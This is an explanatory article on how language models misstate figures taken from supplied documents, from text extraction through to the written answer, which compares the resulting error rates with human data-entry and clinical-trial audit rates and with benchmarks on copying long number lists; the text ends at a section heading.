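# How language models misstate numbers from their sources, and which checks catch it

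## What counts as a misstated number

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer questions from documents they are given, such as a company's accounts, a trial report or a patient's chart. The usual set-up is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and a language model writes its answer from them. The answer should be grounded, meaning that it is based on the supplied documents and not on the model's memory. Sometimes it contains a number that the documents do not support, and this is hard to notice because "5.4%" reads as smoothly as "4.5%".

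*Benford's Curse* (2025), a study of digit bias in language models, notes that "numerical hallucination" has no universally accepted definition and that people use the term for miscounting, miscopying, substitution and invention. Distinguishing these errors is useful because a check that catches one can miss another.

The example throughout is an invented trial. Its report lists 41 events, such as heart attacks, among 512 patients on placebo (8.0%) and 23 among 508 patients on the drug (4.5%). A user asks an assistant how well the drug worked.

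### Where a number can go wrong

An assistant answers from a printed report in four steps: extracting the text, splitting it into passages, retrieving passages, and writing the answer. Any of these steps can introduce an error into a number that the report states correctly. The report itself may also contain a misprint, which is a separate problem about truth, discussed below.

Text extraction, which turns a PDF or a scan into characters, can alter a figure in a company's accounts. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ParseBench-2*, a benchmark from the extraction vendor LlamaIndex, that the model may then state the altered figure as fact, while one wrong digit on a long page barely changes common quality scores. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, converted the 780-page accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat to text. The accounts print interest rates of 11.00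 and 10.00 per cent, but the converter put each decimal point in the table cell below its digits, so the text read 1100 and 1000. Such errors of magnitude affected only 0.09% of the rows with numbers, but they were clustered, so a question about an affected table had little chance of a correct answer.

Misstated numbers are a bigger problem when the source is a scan. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI agents on 70 questions about scanned US Treasury volumes. Misread digits made 7% of answers wrong on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones. The correct answer to one question was $6,679,298,407.45, but 16 of 30 attempts gave $6,679,296,407.45 because the agent misread a faint 8 as a 6. A language model can often correct a misspelt word from the words around it. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of optical character recognition, found that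 models compensate for damaged characters more easily than for damaged structure. But a misread digit usually has no context to correct it from, unless the table includes a total.

Next the system cuts the text into passages, which it will search and supply in place of whole documents. A figure in a table takes its unit and year from a header, and the cut can separate the figure from that header. In the Gujarat accounts, the header giving the unit was a median of 13 lines above the figure, and the unit was either the lakh (100,000) or the crore (10 million), which differ by a factor of 100. When Tamang and colleagues cut the text every 2,000 characters, 18% of the passages with numeric table rows named no unit and 46% named no fiscal year. With a splitter that copied headers into each passage, only 0.3% lacked a unit, but 29% still lacked a year. In the trial report, the same kind of cut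 would leave a row reading "23, 508, 4.5%" with nothing to show which group it describes.

Retrieval then picks the passages that seem to match the question. Numerical documents are full of near-duplicates. The Gujarat accounts, for example, contain 58,791 numbers but only 15,960 different ones. On 24 questions that each asked for a single printed figure, the standard method, which compares numerical representations of meaning, led to a correct answer 12.5% of the time, against 62.5% for plain keyword search. The size of this gap is uncertain, because the test used one document and few questions, and tuning raised the standard method's overall score considerably. Retrieval can also confuse similar labels. *FinRetrieval* (2026), a benchmark of financial lookups, describes agents that fetch Smith & Wesson's figure for the fourth calendar quarter of 2015 when the question refers to the fourth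 fiscal quarter. The company's fiscal year ends in April, so the right figure comes from early 2015. In the invented trial, the equivalent error would be retrieving a table from an interim analysis, with the same row names and slightly smaller counts.

The last step is writing, where the model can still attach a correct number to the wrong thing. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked how many Take-Two Interactive shares the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which the filing lists as the holding of one firm in the group. The group held 2,854,645. Some systems also run the chain in a loop, where a wrong claim from an early round can become context for later ones, as the survey *SoK* (2026) describes.

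### Fidelity and truth

Numerical fidelity means that each number in an answer matches the source, as do its unit and what it describes. The source itself may be wrong. Suppose 42 placebo patients had an event, but the trial report misprints this as 41. An answer that gives 41 is faithful to the report, even though the number is false. If the model instead gives the true number, perhaps recalled from a press release in its training data, the answer is unfaithful, and a reader who checked the report would find no support for it.

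Tambi and colleagues found that in 7 of their 70 tasks, a printed figure disagrees with its own table's totals. One question asks how much the Census Bureau's net outlays for salaries and expenses changed from 1979 to 1980. The printed 1979 subtotal is $50,521,194.74, but the rows above it add up to $50,531,194.75. The increase is 9.13% using the printed subtotal and 9.11% using the sum of the rows. The benchmark accepts only 9.11%, and 8 of 30 attempts answered 9.13%. Across the seven tasks, agents succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 41% on the other tasks. In 30 of the failed replies on these seven tasks, the agent's own check had pointed to the right answer before the agent reported the one based on the printed figure. Whether those replies should count as errors depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An answer of 9.13% would pass a test of copying, but an analyst would want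 the discrepancy mentioned, and a single-number answer cannot include it.

Judging fidelity also requires naming the source. *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a proposal for how publishers might serve data to AI systems, gives the example of AIM ImmunoTech. The company's basic loss per share is $0.12 in the filing used as the reference and $30.92 on the open web, because of share-count changes such as reverse splits. Original filings, later restatements and data aggregators can all differ in this way, so an answer can be faithful to one and not to another.

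A number should count as misstated if it differs from the original document, even if it matches the text extracted from that document, because users mean the document by "the source". For example, an answer that gives the Gujarat interest rate as 1100 per cent matches the extracted text the model received but not the document. A check against only the extracted text will miss this error, so answers have to be compared with the original page.

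### Three kinds of error

Three terms describe how a number departs from its source. In a transcription error, the system finds the right number but writes it down wrongly. In a selection error, it correctly copies a number from the wrong place, such as another year, row or patient group. In a derivation error, it takes correct numbers from the source but calculates, converts or rounds them wrongly. Here are five sentences an assistant might write about the invented trial.

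| Sentence in the answer | What happened | Class |
|---|---|---|
| "On the drug, 32 of 508 patients had an event." | The digits of 23 changed places | Transcription error |
| "On the drug, 8.0% of patients had an event." | The figure belongs to the placebo group | Selection error |
| "On the drug, 23 of 512 patients had an event." | The denominator belongs to the placebo group | Selection error |
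| "The drug reduced events by 3.5%." | The subtraction is right but the unit is wrong | Derivation error |
| "The drug reduced the risk of an event by about 43%." | 1 − (23/508) ÷ (41/512) = 0.435 | No error |

The wrong denominator is easy to miss because 23 of 512 also rounds to 4.5%, so recalculating the percentage doesn't reveal the mistake. The "3.5%" is a more serious error. The gap between 8.0% and 4.5% is 3.5 percentage points, whereas a 3.5% fall from 8.0% would leave 7.7%, so the sentence understates the drug's relative effect about twelvefold. The 43% is correct but appears nowhere in the report, so a program that only searches the source for each number would flag it. A model that started from the rounded percentages would get 43.75% and write 44%. Whether that counts as an error depends on the matching rule, which states when two written numbers count as the same.

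Some cases are borderline. If the assistant divides the 23 events by all 1,020 patients and reports 2.3%, both inputs match the source and the division is correct, but 1,020 is the wrong denominator. Under the definitions above, this is a derivation error because the assistant calculated the result rather than copying it. Zhu and colleagues classify such cases differently. They judge each number separately on its value (do the digits and the arithmetic match the source?), its binding (does it belong to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the answer states?) and whether the cited source supports both. Correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs passes on value but fails on binding, so they put it in the category "right number, wrong account", along with the 256 shares.

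That category made up 68% to 82% of the failing claims for each of the three models they tested. It is broader than selection error because it includes wrong units as well as wrong bases. Excluding claims whose only fault was getting the wrong result from the correct calculation, it still accounted for 54% to 72%, so plain miscopying was the smaller problem in these filings.

### The same errors in a wider taxonomy

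Errors can also be sorted by the stage that caused them. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 types under four stages: splitting, retrieval, reranking (re-sorting the retrieved passages) and generation (writing the answer). The last type, "Numerical Error", covers wrong calculations, wrong quantities and misrepresented figures from the retrieved documents. The paper's example is a derivation error. When asked which of two companies had cut its liabilities more, the model added two figures and credited one company with a $50 million cut instead of $30 million, though it still named the right company.

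Transcription, selection and derivation errors all count as "Numerical Error" when the model makes them while writing its answer. A selection error that begins earlier gets another label. If the assistant gives the placebo group's 8.0% for the drug because the splitter cut off the column header, the error is a "Context Mismatch". If the drug group's row never reached the model, it is "Missed Retrieval". The scheme has no separate stage for text extraction and leaves out faults in the documents themselves, so it covers neither the 1100 per cent figure nor the Census misprint.

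To build their annotated set, Leung and colleagues ran a retrieval system on DragonBall, a collection of questions about finance, law and medicine, and used the small model Llama-3-8B to write the answers. An automatic judge marked 832 of the English answers, about 27%, as wrong. The researchers checked 406 of these by hand and confirmed 377 as errors. They labeled each error with the earliest stage that went wrong and one or more error types within that stage. They plot these human labels but don't state what share of the errors were numerical.

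Their automatic classifier put 16 of the 832 wrong answers (1.9%) under "Numerical Error", and 17 of 1,222 (1.4%) on a second collection, built from Wikipedia. These shares are weak evidence of how often models misstate numbers, because the classifier matched the human choice of type only 40% of the time, the denominator is wrong answers rather than numbers, and a misstated figure with an upstream cause counts under that cause. After the researchers improved splitting and retrieval, wrong answers fell from 832 to 534 while numerical errors rose from 16 to 19, which suggests that better passages did not help the model handle the numbers in them.

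### Rates per number and per answer

An error rate is the number of wrong numbers divided by the number inspected. Clinical data managers use the same definition and often give the rate per 10,000 values, as Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) do in their review, *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*. They report pooled human error rates from 0.14% to 6.57%, depending on the method, and warn that differences in how people count can change a rate by a factor of two or more. In the invented trial, for example, an assistant that misreads 23 as 32 may then calculate an event rate of 6.3% and a relative reduction of 21%, so one slip produces three wrong numbers. Evaluators have to state whether they count slips or wrong numbers. The definition used here counts all three wrong numbers.

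The rate per answer is the share of answers with at least one wrong number. If each number is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the rest, an answer with *n* numbers contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 0.5% per number, or 50 per 10,000, an answer with 20 numbers has about a 9.5% chance of containing an error. With 5 numbers the chance is 2.5%, and with 100 it is 39%. A model can lower its rate per answer just by writing fewer numbers, which is a reason to report both the rate per answer and the rate per number. The two rates are the same in a benchmark like TreasuryQA Bench, where each answer is a single figure.

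The same gap occurs in manual data entry. Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012) measured accuracy separately per question and per form in *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*.

Errors are probably not independent, since misreading the 23 made two other numbers wrong too. When errors cluster, the same error rate per number affects fewer answers. At 0.5% per number, an answer with 20 numbers contains 0.1 wrong numbers on average. If wrong numbers always came in threes, only about 3.3% of answers would be affected. The share could be as low as 0.5%, if every affected answer had all 20 numbers wrong, or as high as 10%, if no answer had more than one wrong, so the 9.5% from the independence formula is close to the worst case.

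## Audits of clinical trial data

A language model's error rate is hard to judge without knowing how often people make the same mistakes, which auditors of clinical trials have measured for decades. Trial staff usually copy numbers from each patient's chart to a case report form, which has a labelled box for every value the trial needs, and then from the form into a database. Auditors compare the database with the form or the chart and count the differences.

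### How often people record a wrong value

Garza and colleagues took 124 error rates from 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008 and pooled them by method. In medical record abstraction, a person finds study data in patients' charts and records them. In optical scanning, software reads completed paper forms. In single entry, one person types the contents of a structured form into a database. In double entry, two people do this independently and a third resolves their disagreements.

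| Method | Pooled error rate (95% interval) | Range across studies, per 10,000 values |
|---|---|---|
| Medical record abstraction | 6.57% (5.51–7.72) | 70–2,784 |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% (0.21–1.60) | 2–358 |
| Single entry | 0.29% (0.24–0.35) | 4–650 |
| Double entry | 0.14% (0.08–0.20) | 4–33 |

Error rates from studies of the same method differ far more than the intervals suggest, even after the reviewers removed nine outliers. A companion paper by Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study*, gives an I² of 99.8% for abstraction, so chance explains almost none of the variation between studies. The interval of 5.51% to 7.72% is an estimate of the average rate, and a new study could easily fall outside it, since the published rates run from 0.7% to 28%.

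The true error rates are probably higher than the published ones. Teams with poor data have less reason to publish an error rate, and Garza and colleagues suspect that teams also tend to choose counting rules that make their rates look lower. All but eight of the papers reported a rate without a comparison group. But the review stops at 2008, before most trials moved to web-based entry with automatic checks, so people who abstract data straight into such a system today may have an error rate below 6.57%.

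One person abstracted the error counts for the meta-analysis from the papers, then reread a tenth of the papers at least a year later. Reliability between the two readings was 97% for the number of values inspected but only 85% for the number of errors, so the pooled rates also contain some abstraction error.

### Why abstraction is the closer comparison

A clerk doing single entry copies values from a form where each one is already in its own box, so most mistakes are transcription errors. An abstractor has to find the value in a chart full of notes, laboratory results and letters, decide which of several blood pressure readings the study needs, and sometimes convert or calculate it, so selection and derivation errors are also possible. Like the abstractor, a model writing a grounded answer has to select the number that answers the question, in its case from the retrieved passages. In the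 company filings that Zhu and colleagues studied, most failing claims attached a correct number to the wrong thing, a mistake that a form with labelled boxes largely prevents.

Most human errors seem to arise in finding the value. *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* (Nahm, Pieper and Cunningham, 2008) compared two kinds of published audit. Audits that checked the database against the case report form found an average of 14 errors per 10,000 values. Audits that checked it against the original records, and so also covered the step from chart to form, found an average of 976.

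There was a similar gap at their own data centre at Duke University. In four trials of addiction treatment, staff wrote the data on structured worksheets, which served as the original record. Audits against those worksheets found 14.3 errors per 10,000 values. In an epilepsy trial, staff abstracted the data from complicated hospital records, and an audit found 139 errors in 3,250 values, or 428 per 10,000. The patients and settings also differed, so the structure of the source may not explain all of this thirtyfold difference.

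Instructions can make up for some missing structure. In a study of newborns with opioid withdrawal, described in the companion paper by Garza and colleagues, staff at 30 US sites abstracted about 1,800 charts. They had training and a guide that listed where in the chart to find each value and where to look if it was missing. The researchers updated the guide whenever a check traced an error to ambiguous wording. The error rate was 2.57% among fields that contained data, well below the pooled 6.57%. But every site received the training, so the lower rate could also be due to easier charts or a different way of counting.

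The human baseline for a grounded answer therefore depends on the question. Looking up one figure in a clean, labelled table is close to keying, where people get about 0.3% of values wrong. Assembling an event rate from a long trial report is closer to chart abstraction, where the error rate is 6.57%. That rate covers more than misstated numbers, because abstraction also includes judgements on which two competent readers can differ, such as whether a drug caused a side effect.

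### How double entry works

Double entry is the standard protection against keying errors. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* (Sanvictores, Lucero and colleagues, 2012) describes how it worked in a vaccine trial of 12,194 children in the Philippines. Nurses, technicians and doctors filled in paper forms, and a supervisor reviewed them. Two data entry officers then independently typed every form into separate databases. A program compared the databases variable by variable and listed every mismatch. Staff checked the paper forms to settle the mismatches, and the team analysed the data only once the two databases agreed exactly.

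Suppose a form contains the number 23. If one officer types 23 and the other types 32, the program flags the field, and whoever checks the form will enter 23. If both type 32, the databases match and the error stays. Double entry also misses errors made on the form itself, such as a nurse writing 32 instead of 23, because it tests only the step from form to database.

Two entries can agree and both be wrong, though reports sometimes treat agreement as accuracy. Shaffer, Doumbia and colleagues (2018), in *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa*, describe a malaria study in which pairs of clerks typed 5,472,360 values without seeing each other's entries. The entries differed for 46,190 values, or 0.84%. A supervisor resolved the differences using the original forms, and the paper reports a final error rate of 0%. That figure means only that no disagreements remained.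 If the clerks were about equally accurate and seldom made the same mistake, each mistyped roughly 0.42% of the values, but nobody knows how often both made the same mistake.

Data managers distinguish discrepancies from errors. A discrepancy is a difference between two recorded values, either or both of which may be wrong, while an error is a value that differs from the truth (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024, *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*). Double entry counts only discrepancies, so estimating the errors that remain requires comparing a sample of the final data with the forms. The research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, in its guide *Paper Survey Data Entry*, requires double entry for all paper surveys and advises having a separate team audit the reconciled data.

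### Why the pooled rate only halves

The pooled error rate for double entry is 0.14%, or 1,400 fields in a million, although in theory double entry should remove almost every keying error. If two clerks each get 0.29% of values wrong, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.0029 × 0.0029 of the fields, or about 8 in a million. The program would still flag those in which the clerks typed different wrong values.

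Two clerks may make the same mistake, since a badly written 1 can look like a 7 to both. The second clerk would have to repeat about half of the first clerk's errors for shared misreadings alone to explain the pooled rate of 0.14%. *A comparison of error detection rates* (2003) measured repeated errors in a Japanese kidney transplant registry. Two operators typed 560 forms and made 358 detected errors in 104,720 fields. A second entry by the other operator caught 88.3% of the errors, and a second entry by the same operator caught 69.0%. If the errors had been independent, both figures would have been above 99%. So people repeat each other's mistakes, and they repeat their own more often. But if the second clerk misses 11.7% of the errors, a rate of 0.29% falls to about 0.034%, which is only a quarter of the pooled rate.

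Some of this overlap arises because errors concentrate in difficult places. In the West African study, the two entries differed for 2.12% of values at one site and 0.015% at another. Applying the overall average to all 5.5 million values predicts that both clerks would be wrong in about 97 fields. Calculating site by site predicts about 208, because nearly all the mismatches came from two of the four sites. Hard fields within a form have the same effect. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials described a trial of 124 patients in which 950 entry errors, mainly in text fields, were found among 229,152 variables.

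Faulty adjudication could also leave errors behind. Two clerks with error rates of 0.29% would disagree on about 0.58% of values. To leave an error rate of 0.14%, the adjudicator would have to choose the wrong value about a quarter of the time, half as often as by guessing. Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16.4% to 30.0% for human inspection in other fields, a range that includes 25%. But adjudicators probably do much better than inspectors unless the handwriting is illegible, because they choose between two values for a flagged field and can check the original form, while inspectors have to notice a fault among many correct items.

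The most likely explanation is that the pooled rates come from different studies. The teams that used double entry had different forms, staff and counting rules from the teams that used single entry, and some single-entry systems had on-screen checks that catch impossible values. Comparisons within one setting show a much larger benefit from double entry. Paulsen and colleagues entered the same questionnaires from hip replacement patients both ways and found 8 errors with single entry and 1 with double entry in 21,608 tick-box fields. At the Duke data centre, Nahm and colleagues found 3.4, 0 and 3.7 errors per 10,000 values in three trials with double entry, compared with 20.3 in a trial where staff had typed the older data only once.

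| Comparison | Single entry, errors per 10,000 | Double entry, errors per 10,000 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rates from different studies | 29 | 14 | 52% |
| Different trials at one data centre | 20.3 | 0 to 3.7 | 82% to 100% |
| Same forms, transplant registry | 34 | 4 (calculated) | 88% |
| Same forms, hip questionnaires | 3.7 | 0.46 | 88% |

None of these comparisons is precise. Paulsen and colleagues had only nine tick-box errors to work with, and they accepted a value as correct whenever single entry, double entry and the scanner all agreed, so they would have missed any misreading common to all three. Still, the evidence suggests that double entry removes roughly 80% to 90% of keying errors. That is much better than the pooled rates imply, but much worse than we would expect if errors in the two entries were independent. Agreement between two people who extract data for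 a medical review, or between two language models, is also less trustworthy the more their errors coincide.

### Source data verification

Someone has to return to the patient's chart to catch a value that was already wrong on the form. Trial teams call this source data verification. Traditionally, a monitor employed by the trial's sponsor visits each hospital and compares the patients' records with the trial data. The hospital's staff then correct any difference that the trial's rules do not explain. Hamidi and colleagues cite estimates that source data verification accounts for 25% to 40% of the cost of a trial.

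Source data verification changes few values. Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, analysed the electronic records of 1,168 completed trials from 53 sponsors. They credited verification with any correction that staff made while a monitor's query was open, or within a set period after the monitor's check if no other query explained it. In the median trial, verification led to corrections in 1.1% of the data. All cleaning methods together corrected 3.7%. The figure for verification ranged from 0.5% in studies of how the body processes a drug to 2.7% in cancer trials.

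The authors worked for drug companies and for Medidata, the software firm that supplied the data, and they wrote for an industry group that had already proposed doing less verification. Their counting rule does not seem to favour that position, since it attributes some corrections to verification that would have been made anyway. But the 1.1% yield is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the data were clean or that the monitors missed many errors. If 1.2% of the values were wrong, verification caught more than nine tenths of the errors. If 6.57% were wrong, as in the pooled abstraction studies, it caught about a sixth.

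Two findings suggest that monitors miss many errors. Monitors verify data by eye. In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned people to different ways of checking typed data, and visual checking left 14 times as many errors. Nahm and colleagues expected trials with more monitoring to have lower error rates but found no such relationship.

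#### Effects on trial results

Others argue that verification is unnecessary because the errors it finds rarely change a trial's conclusion. Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012), in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, tested this on a trial of 533 patients with advanced cancer. They compared the results before and after monitors verified all the important data for every patient. The monitors found 29 deaths missing from the original data and changed 13 dates of death, two of them by a whole year. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of the two groups, was 1.18 both times, because the errors were random and fell about equally on both groups.

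Verification changed a secondary result much more. Before verification, the odds of a tumour responding appeared 2.45 times as high on the experimental treatment. Verification reduced this to 1.67, mostly because the two data sets contained different scans. The verified data were not complete either. Monitors found 125 scans that the original data lacked but missed 35 that the original data included. They also missed four ineligible patients, all of whom the original team had already identified.

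The researchers then compared dates of death with the national death register, and the hazard ratio was again 1.18. They judged this a more efficient way to check survival than visiting hospitals. A register can also reveal that a patient's chart is wrong or out of date, which comparing the trial data with the chart would not show.

ICON6, a trial of the drug cediranib for ovarian cancer, is another case in which the main result held. University researchers ran it with little on-site monitoring and single data entry. When the results were good enough for AstraZeneca to seek a licence, the company paid for full verification. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* (Embleton-Thirsk, Deane and colleagues, 2019) reports that this took 594 days of visits to 63 sites and produced 3,253 queries, about 6.7 per patient. The trial unit also compared its database with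 the case report forms. It found 36 errors in 7,686 key data points (0.47%) and, in a 5% sample of patients, 109 errors in 59,261 supporting data points (0.18%). These rates cover only errors in entering the forms into the database, not errors found by checking against patients' charts, because the contractor that visited the hospitals did not give the unit a summary of its changes.

After all the corrections, the hazard ratio for cancer progression or death was still 0.57. But the corrections raised the p-value from 0.024 to 0.062 in a test of whether the drug's relative effect stayed constant over time, so under the statistical plan the hazard ratio replaced the difference in average time to progression as the main measure.

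Results were similar for keying errors in trials of the deworming drug albendazole. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* found that double entry reduced the errors in four trials but had little effect on the estimates of how well the drug worked. However, Barchard and Pace (2011) warn in *Preventing human error* that one wrong entry can reduce a moderate correlation to zero. Garza and colleagues calculate that error rates common in the literature could force a trial to recruit at least 20% more patients to keep its statistical power.

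Grounded answers don't have this tolerance for random error. A trial result averages over hundreds of patients, so a few wrong values in each group barely change it. A person who asks how many patients had a heart attack on the drug receives one number, and if the model writes 32 instead of 23, no other values offset the error. Evidence that trial results hold up at a 0.5% error rate is therefore little evidence that the same rate is acceptable in grounded answers.

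#### The missing measure of accuracy

No one has established how many errors source data verification misses. Hamidi and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2022 and found 28 articles on the quality of the method, 16 with quantitative results. All 16 judged verification relative to something else, for instance by counting what one form of monitoring missed and another found. None had a set of known correct values, so none could measure the method's sensitivity, the share of real errors it flags. One article treated complete verification as the gold standard but acknowledged that fully verified data still contain errors.

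Hamidi and colleagues therefore warn against cutting verification without knowing how many critical errors would go undetected. But they expect verification to have about as high an error rate as abstraction, since both depend on a person finding the right entry in a chart. They also discuss a 2021 Cochrane review by Klatte and colleagues, which concluded with moderate certainty that monitoring focused on the main risks was no worse than extensive on-site monitoring. They think this may be because the extensive checks were unreliable, so doing fewer of them made little difference. If so, the equal results are no evidence that the data were clean, and the sensible response is to find a better check.

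Regulators have nonetheless moved towards focused checking. The US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on risk-based monitoring in 2013. In 2018 it published a revision of the international Good Clinical Practice guideline, ICH E6(R2), under which sponsors should concentrate on activities that affect patients' safety and the trial's results. The next revision, E6(R3), which the international council adopted in January 2025, also ties the extent of monitoring to risk. Practice changed slowly at first. Hamidi and colleagues cite a survey in which only 20% of trials had reduced source data verification before the COVID-19 pandemic.

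### Acceptable error limits and the choice of denominator

Regulators set no limit on errors in a trial database, so companies set their own. *Measuring Data Quality*, a chapter of the practice guide of the Society for Clinical Data Management, gives the common limits as 50 errors per 10,000 values overall, 0 to 10 for critical values, and 20 to 100 for the rest. Critical values are those that bear on the main measures of a treatment's benefits and harms, and the chapter recommends checking all of them. The society republished the chapter in 2023, but its content dates from 2008. ICON6 used the same overall limit, 0.5%, as its threshold for concern.

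The pooled error rates for single and double entry, 29 and 14 per 10,000, are within the overall limit of 50. The pooled rate for abstraction, 657, is about thirteen times that limit. Trials can still pass because the usual audit compares the database with the case report form, which doesn't test the abstraction. If 50 per 10,000 were adopted as a standard for grounded answers, it would be one that people mostly meet when copying from forms but seldom when working from charts. It would still be somewhat lenient from a reader's point of view, since it could allow a wrong number in nearly one in ten answers that contain 20 numbers.

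*Measuring Data Quality* also advises that when data pass through many steps, auditors should compare the final summaries directly with the original documents, at least for a sample. Grounded answers likewise need to be checked against the original page, not only the extracted text.

Any such limit depends on which values count as inspected. The chapter gives the example of two vendors who audit the same database and find the same 10 errors. One includes fields that the system fills in by default, such as the trial's protocol number, and divides by 100,000 values. The other leaves them out and divides by 50,000, so their error rates are 1 and 2 per 10,000. Auditors can also count the errors differently. If both the month and the year of a date are wrong, an auditor can count one error or two.

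Real studies show even larger differences. In the study of newborns, Garza and colleagues found an error rate of 1.04% when they divided by all fields and 2.57% when they divided only by fields that contained data. Nahm and colleagues excluded fields that the system had calculated or copied from elsewhere, which makes their rates look worse than those of a team that includes such fields. Zeros can also lower a rate. In the albendazole trials, clerks made the fewest errors in Brazil, where few patients had worms and so there were fewer nonzero counts to type.

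A low overall error rate can also hide a problem in the values that matter. Of the 36 errors in the key data of ICON6, 30 were in details of serious adverse events, such as how severe an event was or whether the drug had caused it. Those 30 errors affected only 0.39% of the key data points, but they amounted to about five errors for every 100 serious adverse events. In one of the other errors, a clerk had replaced a date of death with the date the form was completed, which would be called a selection error if a language model had made it.

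The same problem arises when an assistant answers from a source document. Suppose its summary of the invented trial contains 20 numbers. Four are results, and the other 16 are dates, doses and section numbers, which are easy to copy. If the only error is in one result, the error rate is 5% for all the numbers but 25% for the results. An evaluator who reports only the 5% understates the error rate for results by a factor of five, so the results need their own error rate.

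## Laboratory experiments on copying and its causes

A clerk who types values from a clean form gets about 0.3% of them wrong. The closest equivalent for a language model is reproducing a list of numbers from its prompt, which doesn't require it to read a scan, retrieve a passage or calculate anything. In three 2026 studies that tested this, no model copied long lists reliably, but the only study that included lists of 32 numbers or fewer found no errors in them.

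### Copying long lists

In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave 11 freely downloadable models lists of 100, 300 or 500 decimal numbers and told them to write Python code containing every number. The numbers were long, for example 56745205.12641613782888039275. On average, the models reproduced 63.5% of the numbers from lists of 100, 15.7% from lists of 300 and 7.1% from lists of 500. None of the 4,400 runs with lists of 300 or 500 reproduced every number.

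The share of numbers copied varied widely between models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b copied all 100 numbers in every run, but only 74% of 300 and 36% of 500. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, copied 99.7% of 100 numbers and 1.0% of 500. Mistral Large, which is about 40 times bigger, copied only 36% of 100.

These percentages don't measure how often the models misstated a number. A program searched the code for each expected number as an exact string, so it counted a number as missing whether the model had left it out, changed a digit, rounded it or written it in scientific notation. Omission probably explains most of the loss. In 45% of the runs with 300 numbers and 57% of those with 500, the code contained none of the expected numbers, which single-digit errors are very unlikely to cause. The best runs of the two strongest models reproduced 271 and 259 of the 500 numbers,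 which is consistent with a limit on output length. Haque and colleagues suspected such a limit but lacked the output lengths to confirm it.

The results for 100 numbers are consistent with this. Five models averaged at least 97% and the other six at most 45%, and model size does not explain the difference. The five high scorers are OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and three models built on Llama 3, which pack up to three digits into one token, the unit in which a model reads and writes text. The other six generally use one token per digit, so the same list takes more than twice as many tokens and would reach a limit sooner.

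A summary of the invented trial that leaves out the 41 placebo events is incomplete, which is a different problem for the reader than falsely reporting 14 events.

In *SepSeq*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used much shorter numbers, with three decimal places and values between −10 and 10. They asked two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B model to repeat 50 lists in each of five length ranges. The Instruct version answers directly, while the Thinking version writes out its reasoning first.

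| Numbers in the list | Lists copied perfectly, Instruct | Lists copied perfectly, Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2–32 | 100% | 100% |
| 33–128 | 100% | 72% |
| 129–256 | 100% | 32% |
| 257–512 | 14% | 0% |
| 513–1,024 | 0% | 0% |

A whole list failed if it contained a single wrong character, even a stray space, so this test does not distinguish omitted numbers from altered ones either. Sun and colleagues suggest that the Thinking version did worse because its tendency to reason interferes with a purely mechanical task, but they did not test this.

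The third study, *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026), tested stronger models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. In one task the models had to copy strings made of two symbols, between 128 and about 4,100 symbols long. In another they had to turn 200 to 500 simulated measurements into a Python list. All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and accuracy on the longer ones often fell well below 50%. Wen and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, specifically to copy such strings, and it still failed.

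They had deliberately chosen repetitive inputs. The measurements, for instance, repeated the same cycle of 2 to 10 values. In a further test with three of the models, they built strings of 1,000 symbols from a short repeated block, then flipped some symbols at random. The models copied a string correctly less often when more exact repeats remained after the flipping. They also set Gemini to think only briefly and turned thinking off for DeepSeek and Qwen, so the results may understate what these models can do with more effort. The scoring was again all or nothing. A model that loses its place in a repeating list may write only genuine values but too many or too few of them, so a list can fail without containing any altered numbers.

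### What long lists say about an answer with five figures

Haque and colleagues found that the share of numbers copied correctly falls as the list grows, so the 7.1% can't be scaled down to a short answer. We could calculate the chance of an error in five numbers from the results for 500 only if the model copied each number correctly with the same probability at both lengths. The failure seen in long lists may not occur in short answers at all.

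The short lists are more informative. If Sun and colleagues spread the lengths evenly within each range, the Instruct version copied about 14,500 numbers without an error in its 150 lists of up to 256 numbers. When *n* independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), or about 2 per 10,000 here. The pooled human rates are higher, at 29 per 10,000 for single entry and 14 for double entry. At the upper limit of 2 per 10,000, about 0.1% of answers with five figures would contain a copying error. The lists of 32 or fewer contained only about 850 numbers in total, so on their own they give an upper limit of 1.8% of such answers.

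This result comes from one model copying four-digit numbers from clean text, and errors within a list may not be independent. Still, it suggests that a capable model rarely miscopies five figures when it is clear which five to copy. That fits the company filings Zhu and colleagues studied, where plain miscopying was the smaller problem. The copying tests may be more useful as evidence of how models find their place in a text.

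### How models lose their place

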